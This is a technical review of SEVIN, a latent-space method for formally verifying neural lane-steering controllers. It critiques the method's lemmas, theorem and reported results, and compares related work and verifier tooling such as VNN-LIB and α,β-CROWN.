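Parameshwaran and Wang describe drawing codes at random from the Gaussian-mixture prior and keeping those that belong to the labelled set, but their formula for the hull uses the encoded frames. A random draw from a continuous distribution practically never matches one of finitely many codes, so the formula is the version to follow. Because R is a round ball, the enlarged hull has rounded edges and no finite list of corners for Quickhull to find. Replacing the ball with a small cube of half-width ε would fix this, since the cube contains the ball and the sum of two polytopes is again a polytope.

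### The five properties

Each property pairs a region with the interval of steering values that the composed network H must stay in:

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Safety 1 | On left-turn codes, never steer right | for all z in C₋: H(z) ≤ 0 |
| Safety 2 | On right-turn codes, never steer left | for all z in C₊: H(z) ≥ 0 |
| Performance 1 | On codes of moderate left turns, steer moderately left | for all z in C[−0.4, −0.1]: −0.4 ≤ H(z) ≤ −0.1 |
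| Performance 2 | On nearly straight road, steer nearly straight | for all z in C[−0.1, 0.1]: −0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.1 |
| Performance 3 | On codes of moderate right turns, steer moderately right | for all z in C[0.1, 0.4]: 0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.4 |

The safety properties are weak on their own, because a controller that always outputs zero satisfies both but leaves the road at the first bend. The first and third performance properties rule out this controller. However, no performance property covers steering values beyond 0.4, so on the sharpest bends the properties constrain only the sign of the output.

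If a code z lies in both C₋ and C₊, the safety properties require H(z) ≤ 0 and H(z) ≥ 0, so H(z) must be zero. A trained network is very unlikely to output exactly zero throughout a region with any volume, so if C₋ and C₊ overlap, at least one of the two properties is almost certainly false. The same reasoning applies to neighbouring performance regions, whose intervals share an end point at 0.1 or −0.1. On clean frames, the verifier proved all five properties for both controllers, so these regions almost certainly did not overlap. That leaves gaps between them, so some frames with steering values near 0.1 or −0.1 probably fall under no performance property.

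### Which steering value labels a frame

Parameshwaran and Wang describe the autopilot's recorded steering value as the frame's label. However, their formula for the frames behind a region, Xᵢ = {x in X : F(x) in Aᵢ}, sorts them by the output of the controller under test.

Suppose a controller is correct except that it reverses the sign of every steering value. With the autopilot's labels, it fails both safety properties. If the controller's own outputs supply the labels, all the right bends go into C₋, where the controller steers left, as Safety 1 requires. It then passes all five properties whenever the correct controller does. For the properties to mean what the table's wording suggests, the regions must come from the autopilot's labels or another source independent of F.

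### The two lemmas behind the construction

Lemma 1 is meant to justify sampling codes by action. It states that for every action a in the dataset, the codes with that action have positive probability under the prior p(z). The proof concludes that the integral of p(z) over the set of encoded frames with action a is positive because the set is not empty. But the set is finite, so the integral of the density over it is zero.

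The lemma holds if it uses all codes z for which H(z) is within some tolerance of a, instead of the recorded codes. H is continuous, so if H(z) is exactly a for one code, H(z) is also within the tolerance for every code in a small ball around it. A Gaussian mixture has positive density everywhere, so the ball has positive probability.

The proof of Lemma 2 has a more serious gap. The lemma states that any code in Cᵢ decodes to an image that forms a pair with an action in Aᵢ. The argument is that every corner of the hull has an action in Aᵢ, that Aᵢ is an interval, and that every other code in the hull is a weighted average of corners. The lemma would follow if averaging codes also averaged their actions, as it does when the action is a linear function of the code plus a constant. But neither the decoder nor the controller is linear, so the argument does not establish the lemma.

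The lemma's meaning depends on which action it refers to. If it refers to the controller's action, it states that H(z) lies in Aᵢ for every z in Cᵢ. This is the specification itself, so there would be nothing left to verify. If it refers to the right action for the road in the decoded image, it states that the specification is a reasonable requirement for the controller. No verifier can confirm this, because nobody has a formula for the right action.

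The verifier takes H, a region and an interval as input. It uses neither lemma, so its result about these inputs is valid even if both lemmas are false. Lemma 2 matters for whether the region can be called "the right bends".

One could try to make the lemma true by design. *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a nonlinear encoder can divide a system's states into non-convex regions. It restricts the encoder to an invertible linear map plus a constant, which makes every region a convex polytope. Such a map keeps the number of dimensions, so it cannot compress a 5,120-pixel frame into eight numbers. For SEVIN, it might be more practical to train one latent variable to follow the steering value. Each action's codes would then fill a convex slab between two parallel planes.

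### How a hull takes in the wrong codes

Lemma 2 can fail even with a single latent variable. Suppose the correct steering value for code z is 0.1|z|. Right bends in sunshine have codes between −2.2 and −1.8, right bends in shade have codes between 1.8 and 2.2, and straight road has codes near 0. The correct steering values for all the right bends are between 0.18 and 0.22, so their codes belong to the region for [0.1, 0.4].

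The hull of the two clusters is the interval from −2.2 to 2.2, which includes the straight road in the middle. A perfect controller outputs 0 at z = 0 and so violates the property, while a controller that outputs 0.2 everywhere satisfies it, even though it would turn right on a straight road. The two-standard-deviation rule also includes the straight road, because the right-bend codes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2, which gives an interval from −4 to 4.

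Building one hull for each cluster solves the problem here, since the perfect controller then passes verification on both [−2.2, −1.8] and [1.8, 2.2]. The sixteen components of SEVIN's mixture prior could serve as clusters, but this would require more calls to the verifier.

Bad hulls can also be detected by counting the codes with other labels that lie inside them. A code lies in a hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the corners, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and a linear program can decide whether such weights exist. SEVIN's two-dimensional plots, in which codes with similar steering values cluster together, can't replace this test because they are made with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together but does not preserve the straight lines that define a hull.

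### Two standard deviations in eight dimensions

In one dimension, about 95 per cent of a Gaussian lies within two standard deviations of its mean. In eight dimensions the same rule keeps far less, because the squared distance from the mean adds up eight squared deviations. For a standard Gaussian the typical distance is about √8 ≈ 2.8, which is already outside the limit. The share within a Euclidean distance of 2 is

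1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) ≈ 0.143,

or about 14 per cent. Keeping 95 per cent would take a radius of about 3.9. If the limit of two applies to each coordinate separately, the share is 0.9545⁸, or about 69 per cent.

The proof of Lemma 2 uses the Euclidean distance, with a single number σ for all eight dimensions. If σ is the spread along one dimension and the codes are roughly Gaussian, the rule discards about six frames in seven. Parameshwaran and Wang call their hull an under-approximation and enlarge it to bring back edge cases, but enlarging a ball of radius 2 by 0.05 raises the share of codes inside it only from 14.3 to 16.2 per cent. If σ is instead the root-mean-square distance from the mean, the limit becomes 2√8 ≈ 5.7 times the spread along one dimension, and the rule discards almost nothing. Readers of SEVIN's results would want to know what share of the recorded codes lies inside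 each region, which is easy to count.

### Polytopes and boxes

Many verifiers work on boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each input. *Verified SHAP* (2026), for example, defines bound propagation over boxes. Parameshwaran and Wang write their specifications in VNN-LIB, a standard file format they describe as a way to set bounds on each input and output. If the verifier received only bounds on the eight latent variables, it checked the smallest box containing each hull.

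This box can be far larger than the hull. For example, the hull of the sixteen points ±e₁, …, ±e₈, which lie one unit from the origin along each axis, fills only 1/8! = 1/40,320 of the box around it. This is an extreme case, and a hull of many scattered codes fills more of its box. But even the box around a ball of radius 2 has corners 5.7 standard deviations from the mean, where the decoder was trained on hardly any codes.

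A proof over the box also holds for the hull, so replacing the hull with the box is sound. However, a "violated" result becomes harder to interpret, because the counterexample may lie in a corner of the box far from any real frame. Overlaps also become more likely, since two boxes are disjoint only if at least one coordinate separates them. If SEVIN's verifier worked on boxes, its two safety proofs therefore imply that a single latent variable separates all the kept left-turn codes from all the kept right-turn codes, which anyone with the codes could check.

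Linear relaxation can in principle handle regions other than boxes. It produces a lower bound of the form H(z) ≥ a·z + c, and only the last step, finding the smallest value of a·z + c, depends on the shape of the region, as *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) explains. On a hull, the smallest value occurs at a corner, so the verifier only has to check the corners. For the bound z₁ + … + z₈, the minimum is −1 on the hull of the sixteen points above and −8 on the surrounding box. Enlarging the hull by a ball of radius ε lowers the minimum by ε‖a‖. The same minimization also tightens the limits on the neurons inside the network.

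Describing a hull by its flat faces is less attractive because there can be so many of them. In eight dimensions, 1,000 corners can produce up to about 41 billion faces, although random points produce far fewer. A few well-chosen linear constraints may be a good compromise. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input region during verification, and one of its two versions then encloses what remains in the tightest box.

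### Line segments between two codes

Earlier work used simpler latent sets, such as the line segments in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020). Mirman, Gehr and Vechev encoded a portrait and its mirror image as e₁ and e₂ and considered every code e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) with α between 0 and 1. These codes decode to the same head at intermediate angles. A second network detected 40 attributes, such as baldness, and the property was that an attribute's result stays the same along the whole segment.

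Segments suit ReLU networks because these networks bend a segment only where some neuron's input crosses zero. Cutting the segment at these points gives a chain of straight pieces that describes the outputs exactly. The decoder produced so many pieces that exact computation often ran out of memory, so Mirman and colleagues replaced runs of short pieces with boxes. They could also bound the fraction of the segment on which a property holds by adding up the shares of the segment that lead to acceptable outputs.

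For one portrait from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same as the head turned. When they moved another portrait's code along a segment in the direction that adds a moustache, 30 attributes provably stayed the same. They also proved that the "no beard" attribute kept its value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. Two verifiers that enclose the possible images in convex sets proved nothing in a similar test on handwritten digits. Any convex set that contains a face and its mirror image also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which shows two overlaid faces instead of a turned head.

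A segment can express the property that the result stays the same while one image turns into another. It has no volume, so a proof about it doesn't cover any codes beside it, however close they are. The decoder also determines which images lie between the two ends. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that a face may change gender as it turns from one orientation to another, and that an image rotated by 90 degrees may appear between an original and a copy rotated by 30 degrees.

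Their framework, GCert, starts from one image and moves its code in a direction that should change only one feature. To find such directions, it computes how each latent variable changes each pixel, removes noise from the resulting matrix and extracts orthogonal directions from it. During training, an additional loss discourages sudden jumps by making the image decoded from a point between two codes more like a blend of the two codes' images. Too much weight on this loss would produce the double exposures that Mirman and colleagues wanted to avoid, so training also needs the generator's ordinary loss to balance it.

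GCert's most relevant test concerns steering. Yuan and colleagues took 500 dashcam frames of 256 by 128 pixels, added rain or fog with a generator and tried to prove that the network kept its steering decision up to a given strength:

| Weather | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% proved | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

The verifier in this test was incomplete, so some of the failures may come from loose bounds. On handwritten digits, GCert used a complete method to find the largest rotation that leaves the classification unchanged. This averaged 41.1 degrees for a simple three-layer network and 90 degrees for a six-layer network whose training data included rotated digits. In face recognition, changes to the eyes were the most harmful of those tested, and the network's output stayed the same on only 60.3 to 69.7 per cent of the segment.

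Yuan and colleagues argue that their segments contain all the changed images and no others. Their continuity condition ensures that different codes give different images, but it does not show that every real foggy frame has a code on the segment. They left rotations and shifts out of the driving test because these change the correct steering value. SEVIN's regions can include such changes because they group frames by steering value instead of starting from one frame.

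### Balls around a code

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, gave the latent set some volume. They used a conditional VAE, whose decoder G receives the original image x as well as a code, and verified a classifier on

S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and spread that a network computes for x, so δ measures the radius in units of that spread. They trained a separate generator for each kind of change, with sigmoid outputs that required a refinement of the verifier. For 100 correctly classified images per change, the number proved robust was:

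| Images and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

Each generator has its own σ(x), so δ = 0.2 may stand for a slight change in one row and a large one in another. The results therefore don't establish that the digit classifier handles brightness better than rotation in any absolute sense. Comparisons between classifiers under the same generator are more reliable. Two training methods gave similar accuracy on samples of sheared digits, 78.7 and 79.5 per cent, but at δ = 0.1 Wu and colleagues could prove robustness for 37.0 per cent of the images with the first and 73.8 per cent with the second.

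A ball in latent space can be used to state that the controller's answer for one image stays the same under moderate changes to its latent variables. Covering all left bends would take many overlapping balls. Closed-loop studies often use a box of physical conditions instead, such as ranges of the car's offset and heading.

### Latent sets without a decoder in the proof

In all these methods, the verifier must pass the latent set through the decoder. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) removes this step from verification. It splits the network under test into early layers, which extract features from the image, and a final part, which computes the answer. After the early layers it attaches an invertible encoding head, a small network e that converts the features into a latent code of the same length. The verifier starts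 from a set of codes, applies the inverse of e to get features, and passes these through the final part. Training the latent space and turning counterexamples into images still require a decoder.

Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of latent set: a segment between two codes, a range along latent variables trained to represent a named change, and a box that allows every latent variable to vary by ε around a code. They worked with portraits, traffic signs, rendered 3D objects, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For 100 segments between portraits and their mirror images, at 64 by 64 pixels, the results were:

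| Pipeline, 32 latent variables | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deep decoder (ResNet18) | 0 | 42 | 58 | none proved |
| Invertible encoding head | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |

The speed is impressive, but the proof counts are not directly comparable, because each pipeline has its own latent space and the segments contain different images. The box sets were much harder to verify. With 32 latent variables, the largest provable ε was 0.01, and fewer than a tenth of the boxes could be verified at that size. SEVIN's regions, by contrast, span whole clusters of frames. Its task is easier because it has eight latent dimensions, cropped lane markings and wide steering intervals, but the difference is still a good reason to check how large its regions are.

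This shortcut has a drawback for a steering controller, because the code depends on the controller's own early layers. If they encode an unrecorded left bend incorrectly, its code may fall outside the left-bend region, where the proof doesn't apply. SEVIN's encoder is separate from the controller, so a controller error on a decoded left bend would show up as a wrong value of H.

Hanspal and Lomuscio also measure whether a latent set contains the codes of the images it is meant to cover. They render an object at intermediate poses, encode these images and compute how far the codes lie from the segment between the two extreme poses. The distances were mostly small compared with those in an untrained latent space. One could test SEVIN's hulls in a similar way by driving the simulated car through lane positions and bends missing from the training set, encoding the frames, and counting how many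 codes fall inside the region for their steering value.

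## Running the verifier on the decoder and controller together

With a latent region C and an interval of actions A in hand, what remains is mostly file handling:

1. Switch both networks from training to evaluation mode and feed the decoder's output into the controller, which gives the composed network H.
2. Export H to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks.
3. Write the property in VNN-LIB, the companion format for specifications.
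4. Give both files and a time limit to a verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

It helps to test the exported ONNX file before step 4 by running it on a few hundred random codes and comparing the results with F(D(z)) in the original software. For example, if the decoder outputs brightness from 0 to 1 and the controller expects 0 to 255, the verifier will analyse the wrong network without warning.

### Writing the property and reading the answer

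A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, not the property itself. For the first safety property, "on left-turn codes, never steer right", the core of the file would look like this, with invented limits and six of the eight latent variables left out:

```
(assert (>= X_0 -1.5))
(assert (<= X_0 0.3))
...
(assert (>= X_7 -0.8))
(assert (<= X_7 1.1))
(assert (>= Y_0 0.0))
```

X_0 to X_7 are the latent variables and Y_0 is the steering value. The verifier searches for a code within the limits whose steering value is zero or more. If there is none, then H(z) < 0 for every code within the limits, which is slightly stricter than SEVIN's H(z) ≤ 0. A performance property such as −0.4 ≤ H(z) ≤ −0.1 needs an "or" in the last line, because a code violates it if the steering value is either below −0.4 or above −0.1.

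This convention makes the answers easy to misread. Ladner and colleagues explain that in the verification competition, "sat" means that some input satisfies the file's conditions, so a counterexample exists, and "unsat" means that the property holds. Parameshwaran and Wang do the reverse, writing SAT when the tool shows that the property holds and UNSAT otherwise. A reader who applied the competition's convention to their results on clean frames would conclude that both controllers failed all five properties, when both passed all five.

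The "otherwise" in that definition is also a problem, because UNSAT then covers both a controller that fails and a verifier that reaches no conclusion. SEVIN's tables list no counterexample or run time for the UNSAT entries, so a reader cannot tell which happened. A repeat of the experiment would be clearer if it recorded "violated" and "unknown" separately and kept every counterexample.

SEVIN also writes its general specification with the "always" operator of temporal logic. But H does not represent time, so "always" here means only "for every code in C".

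### Why the two networks go in together

One could instead compute limits on each pixel of the decoded images and then verify the controller over those limits. A camera with two pixels is enough to show what goes wrong. Let z range over [0, 1], and let

D(z) = (z, 1 − z) and F(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

If the two pixels can each take any value in [0, 1] independently, F ranges from −1, when both are black, to 1, when both are white. These bounds are exact for that set of inputs, so a better verifier for F would not tighten them. But the decoder outputs the pixel values z and 1 − z, which are never both black or both white. The joined network therefore computes H(z) = z + (1 − z) − 1, which is 0 for every z.

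Joining the files only helps if the verifier tracks how the pixels depend on z. Interval bound propagation keeps only each pixel's range, so it still returns [−1, 1] for the joined network. Splitting the range of z into n equal pieces narrows this to [−1/n, 1/n], so proving that H stays within 0.1 of zero by repeated halving takes 16 pieces. Linear relaxation gets 0 without any splitting, because it writes both pixels as functions of z and the z terms cancel.

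Zonotopes also keep track of how the pixels depend on each other. A zonotope is the set of all points c + g₁β₁ + … + g_qβ_q, where c is a centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each β ranges over [−1, 1]. The two-pixel images form the zonotope (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)β. Applying F gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + (0.5 − 0.5)β = 0. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes how a nonlinear layer adds new β's for its approximation errors but keeps the old ones, so the output set of a deep network is still expressed in terms of the original inputs.

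### What Theorem 1 needs

SEVIN's Theorem 1 is meant to justify the switch from images to codes. It states that minimising F over the decoded images D(C) is equivalent to minimising H over the codes C. This is true, and there is a simpler proof than the published one. An image x belongs to D(C) exactly when x = D(z) for some z in C. So F on D(C) and H on C take the same set of values, with the same minimum and maximum.

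That argument works for any two functions, so the result holds despite two problems in Parameshwaran and Wang's longer proof. Their proof uses their two lemmas, the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks and the claim that D is a bijective linear map within each linear region. The last claim is false in general, because the decoder returns a constant image wherever all the ReLUs of one layer are off. Their decoder is also not piecewise linear, since it ends in a sigmoid.

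The wording does cause one small error, because the theorem is stated for local minima and the equivalence can fail for those. Let C = [−1, 2], D(z) = |z| and F(x) = −x. Then z = −1 is a local minimum of H, since H equals −1 there and is larger at all nearby codes in C. But D(−1) = 1 is not a local minimum of F over the outputs of D, because F is smaller just above 1, and D produces those values from codes just above z = 1. A verifier needs the global minimum, so the error doesn't matter in practice.

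The main problem is at the end of the proof, which replaces D(Cᵢ) with Xᵢ, the set of recorded images for the action interval Aᵢ. The proof concludes that minimising F over Xᵢ is equivalent to minimising H over Cᵢ, but nothing in it supports this. In the two-pixel example, if the camera delivers the frame (0.6, 0.6), the controller returns 0.2. The decoder cannot produce this frame because its two pixels always add up to 1, so the result that H is 0 everywhere is correct but does not cover this frame.

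### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

Each time the verifier calculates bounds, it has to work through the decoder as well as the controller, which takes more computation than the controller alone. But it has only eight inputs to split.

Cutting an input range narrows the range of every neuron that depends on it, so input splitting works with sigmoids as well as ReLUs, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes. Splitting is feasible with eight latent variables but can still take a lot of computation, because halving every range once gives 256 boxes, twice gives 65,536, and three times gives nearly 17 million.

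Which range the verifier cuts therefore matters a good deal. The simplest rule cuts the longest edge of the box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool, also describes a rule that uses the linear lower limit a·z + c from the last calculation to find the most sensitive input. Suppose this limit is 0.01z₁ + 2z₂ and the box is 4 wide in z₁ and 1 wide in z₂. The longest edge is z₁, but z₁ can change the limit by only 0.04, while z₂ can change it by 2. A latent space may well contain variables like z₁ that the decoder barely uses, so the longest-edge rule could waste most of its cuts.

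*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out that splitting a neuron is sound because a ReLU's two phases cover every case. The difficulty is again choosing what to split. Computing the exact benefit of splitting a neuron can take two further passes through the network, which is too slow when thousands of neurons are unstable. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses a rough estimate instead. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), the default rule in α,β-CROWN limits the more careful comparison to a short list of k candidates.

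PyRAT, another competition entrant, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks, while CORA, the tool of Koller and colleagues, splits both at once. A composed network has few inputs but very many neurons, so it does not clearly fit either of PyRAT's cases. Splitting inputs first seems better, because each split tightens the bounds on both the decoder and the controller.

A network with few inputs can still require many subproblems. The networks in the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark have five inputs and 300 neurons, yet Koller and colleagues needed 133,438 subproblems for one instance when they switched off their main improvement. A composed network that needed as many would take a day and a half at about a second per subproblem, which is roughly the time Geng and colleagues' faster linear method needed per box. Graphics processors shorten this by handling many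 boxes at once.

The improvement uses the shared β's to discard safe inputs. In the paper's example, the input set is a square with coordinates β₁ and β₂, and the first output is 1 + 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂. If outputs of at least 1.5 are unsafe, an unsafe input must satisfy β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. This leaves a triangle in one corner that covers an eighth of the square, and the verifier can drop the rest. Over the instances that both versions solved, the improvement cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on the collision-avoidance networks and from 4,402 to 1,529 on a sentence classifier with 30 inputs.

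SEVIN's successful runs all finished within two seconds, so the verifier probably needed few splits, if any. Having only eight inputs can help even then, because a verifier can write the bounds on each neuron directly as linear functions of z, with eight coefficients and a constant. The same method over pixels needs up to 5,120 coefficients for every neuron.

### Sigmoid outputs

If the decoder ends in a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), splitting neurons cannot fully remove the approximation error, because a sigmoid, unlike a ReLU, stays curved however often the verifier splits its range. Splitting sigmoids can still tighten the limits, and *Closing the Loop* describes a rule for choosing which ones to split. The rule estimates the benefit of splitting a sigmoid by carrying linear limits from it straight back to the input.

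Wu and colleagues worked on this problem when verifiers could only enclose a sigmoid once, between two lines, and had no way to continue if that failed. Their method refines the enclosure only where a failed proof shows that it matters:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two lines and encode the rest of the network exactly.
2. Ask a verifier (they use one called Marabou) for a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds.
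3. If there is one, check each sigmoid in it. Say the counterexample gives a sigmoid the input p and the output q. If q is the true value at p for every sigmoid, the counterexample is genuine.
4. Otherwise, add a bound made of two line segments that meet on the true curve at p, so that the pair (p, q) is no longer allowed. Go back to step 2.

For a sigmoid with inputs in [0, 4], the lower bound is the straight line joining the curve's end points, at heights 0.5 and 0.982. At input 2 this line has height 0.741, but the sigmoid's true value is 0.881, so a counterexample that uses the output 0.75 there is spurious. The new lower bound has two line segments, one from 0.5 at input 0 to 0.881 at input 2, and one from there to 0.982 at input 4. It never rises above the curve, so the method stays sound, and it rules out the output 0.75 at input 2.

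Wu and colleagues measured the largest latent radius δ for which each method could prove a classifier robust, raising δ in steps of 0.02. Each figure is an average over 100 images:

| Images, change and networks | Two lines, no splitting | ReLU splitting added | Sigmoid refinement added | Time, ReLU splitting | Time, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, shear, small | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 7.8 s | 84.1 s |
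| Digits, shear, large | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 75.7 s | 163.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, fog, small | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 33.5 s | 140.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, fog, large | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 | 7.9 s | 140.2 s |

Refinement helped modestly for all ten pairs of networks tested. ReLU splitting raised the provable radius by 25 to 41 per cent, and refining the sigmoids added another 4 to 13 per cent, on average less than one step of the search. Each time is for the largest radius that the method proved, so the times are not for identical problems.

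The gain was larger on networks that use sigmoids throughout. For a nine-layer classifier under pixel-level changes, refinement raised the number of images with proofs from 57 to 96 out of 99. That makes sense, since all the looseness in such a network comes from sigmoids, while a decoder has only one sigmoid layer.

Refining every sigmoid from the start did not work well. With two or three segments per sigmoid, the provable radius for digits was smaller than with plain ReLU splitting in five of six cases, presumably because the extra segments slowed the solver more than they helped. Wu and colleagues' latent codes also have eight numbers, so cutting the latent ball into boxes could also have tightened the bounds on the sigmoids, but they do not test this.

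### How a run goes wrong

When its bounds are too loose, the verifier may return "unknown" or reach its time limit with a growing list of undecided boxes. A search for counterexamples helps to tell whether the bounds are loose or the property is false. Suppose the property is that the steering value H(z) is at most 0, and the verifier's upper bound is 0.3. If a gradient search over the region never finds a value above −0.15, the property may be true, and smaller boxes or a tighter method are worth trying. If the search finds a value of 0.05, the property is false and no verifier can prove it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, searches first and computes bounds only if it finds no counterexample.

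A verifier that runs out of memory usually crashes. The image layer in the middle of the composed network is a likely cause of the shortage. Suppose the layer before it has 64 channels of 40 by 32 values, or 81,920 neurons. A backward calculation that stores one coefficient for each pair of neuron and pixel needs 419 million coefficients, about 1.7 gigabytes, for the lower limits and the same amount for the upper ones. A 24-gigabyte card like the one in SEVIN's experiments would then hold seven boxes at a time. Tools can save memory by exploiting the structure of convolutions, and the user can put fewer boxes in each batch or switch to a bounding method that needs less memory.

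If the tool cannot take a polytope as input, the user may replace it with a box, and the verifier will then run without an error. Parameshwaran and Wang do not say how they passed their hulls to the verifier. They seem likely to have used boxes, because Ladner and colleagues note that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express linear constraints that combine several variables. Version 2.0, released in 2026, removes this limitation for tools that support it.

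There is also a workaround for the older format. A competition benchmark built on the aircraft-taxiing controller of Katz and Corso's group needed to compare the network's output with a linear function of its inputs. Its designers added a skip connection, which copies the inputs to the output layer, followed by a linear layer. The same method works for a hull with faces aⱼ·z ≤ bⱼ. Each face becomes an extra output aⱼ·z − bⱼ, and a counterexample must make all of these outputs zero or negative and also make the controller steer the wrong way. The verifier can discard a box once it proves that one extra output is positive throughout it, because the whole box then lies outside the hull. This is practical only if the hull has a manageable number of faces. Another option is a constrained zonotope, which adds linear conditions on the β's and can represent any convex polytope.

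A counterexample can disappear on a second evaluation because programs that add the same numbers in different orders round them differently. In the 2026 competition, the organisers re-ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. The input had to satisfy the file's conditions exactly. If the output satisfied them only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

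Rounding can invalidate proofs too, because their theory assumes exact arithmetic, and the error gives no visible sign. SEVIN's safety properties are vulnerable because their threshold is zero and the regions include very slight bends. The final limit is worth checking, since an upper limit of −0.01 leaves plenty of room for rounding error but −0.0000001 does not. Repeating the run in 64-bit arithmetic and checking the same two files with a second tool are sensible precautions. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty in the 2026 competition for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample.

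The decoded image D(z) should still be inspected when a counterexample passes these checks. Wu and colleagues point out that the counterexample may reveal a fault in the generator instead of the network under test. If D(z) shows a clear left bend and the controller steers right, the controller is at fault. If D(z) shows the doubled, half-bright markings of a blurred reconstruction, the decoder may need more training data near z.

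## Comparing latent and pixel-level verification

Parameshwaran and Wang tested two controllers on their lane track: NvidiaNet, a compact convolutional network for steering, and the deeper ResNet18. They checked the two safety and three performance properties on clean frames and on frames with altered brightness or added blur. They then repeated a few of the checks directly on pixels.

### SEVIN's results

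The table shows how long each proof took, in seconds. "Failed" means that the verifier did not prove the property, either because the property is false or because the limits were too loose to decide.

| Controller and frames | Safety 1 | Safety 2 | Perf. 1 | Perf. 2 | Perf. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet, clean | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| NvidiaNet, brightness level 1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.33 | failed |
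| NvidiaNet, brightness level 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.39 | failed |
| NvidiaNet, blur level 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| NvidiaNet, blur level 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 | failed |
| ResNet18, clean | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| ResNet18, brightness level 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| ResNet18, brightness level 2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| ResNet18, brightness level 3 | 0.71 | failed | 0.61 | 0.59 | failed |
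| ResNet18, blur level 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| ResNet18, blur level 2 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| ResNet18, blur level 3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.82 |

On clean frames the verifier proved every property, in 0.37 to 0.82 seconds. On altered frames it proved 45 of 50.

All five failures concern right turns. Four are of Performance 3 (steer moderately right on moderate right turns) and one is of Safety 2 (never steer left on right-turn codes). Performance 3 also took the longest on clean frames for both controllers. Perhaps the track has fewer right bends, so the autoencoders draw them less well, or perhaps the right-turn regions are larger. The published results don't include the number of frames or the size of each region, which would help to settle this.

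The paper's description of these results doesn't match the table in three places. Parameshwaran and Wang write that every run took less than a second, but one took 1.82 seconds. They write that NvidiaNet fails Performance 3 at both levels of both disturbances, but it passed at the mildest blur. They also write that ResNet18 starts to fail at level 3 of both disturbances, but it passed all five properties under the heaviest blur. The time for Safety 1 at level 3 is 0.7109 seconds under both brightness and blur, which looks like a copying error.

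They conclude that ResNet18 is the more robust controller. At the two levels where they tested both controllers, NvidiaNet failed 3 of 20 runs and ResNet18 failed none. That favors ResNet18, but all three failures involve the same property, and some or all of them may be cases the verifier could not decide.

### The time saved

For the pixel-level comparison, α,β-CROWN checked the two safety properties on the controllers without the decoder, using frames with altered brightness. The paper does not state the brightness level, so the table lists these running times beside those of the latent runs at level 1.

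| Controller and property | Pixel-level | Latent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NvidiaNet, Safety 1 | 3.21 s | 0.41 s | 7.8 |
| NvidiaNet, Safety 2 | 4.17 s | 0.37 s | 11.1 |
| ResNet18, Safety 1 | 4.26 s | 0.62 s | 6.9 |
| ResNet18, Safety 2 | 4.96 s | 0.57 s | 8.8 |

Reducing the number of inputs 640-fold, from 5,120 to eight, made verification about 7 to 11 times faster. The verifier has to analyze the decoder as well as the controller, so there was no reason to expect a proportional speedup.

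Parameshwaran and Wang infer that their approach scales better to larger networks, but their four runs don't support this. Moving from NvidiaNet to ResNet18 made the latent runs 50 per cent slower and the pixel-level runs only 19 and 32 per cent slower. With so few runs, the difference may be chance, but testing a claim about scaling would require a series of controllers of increasing size.

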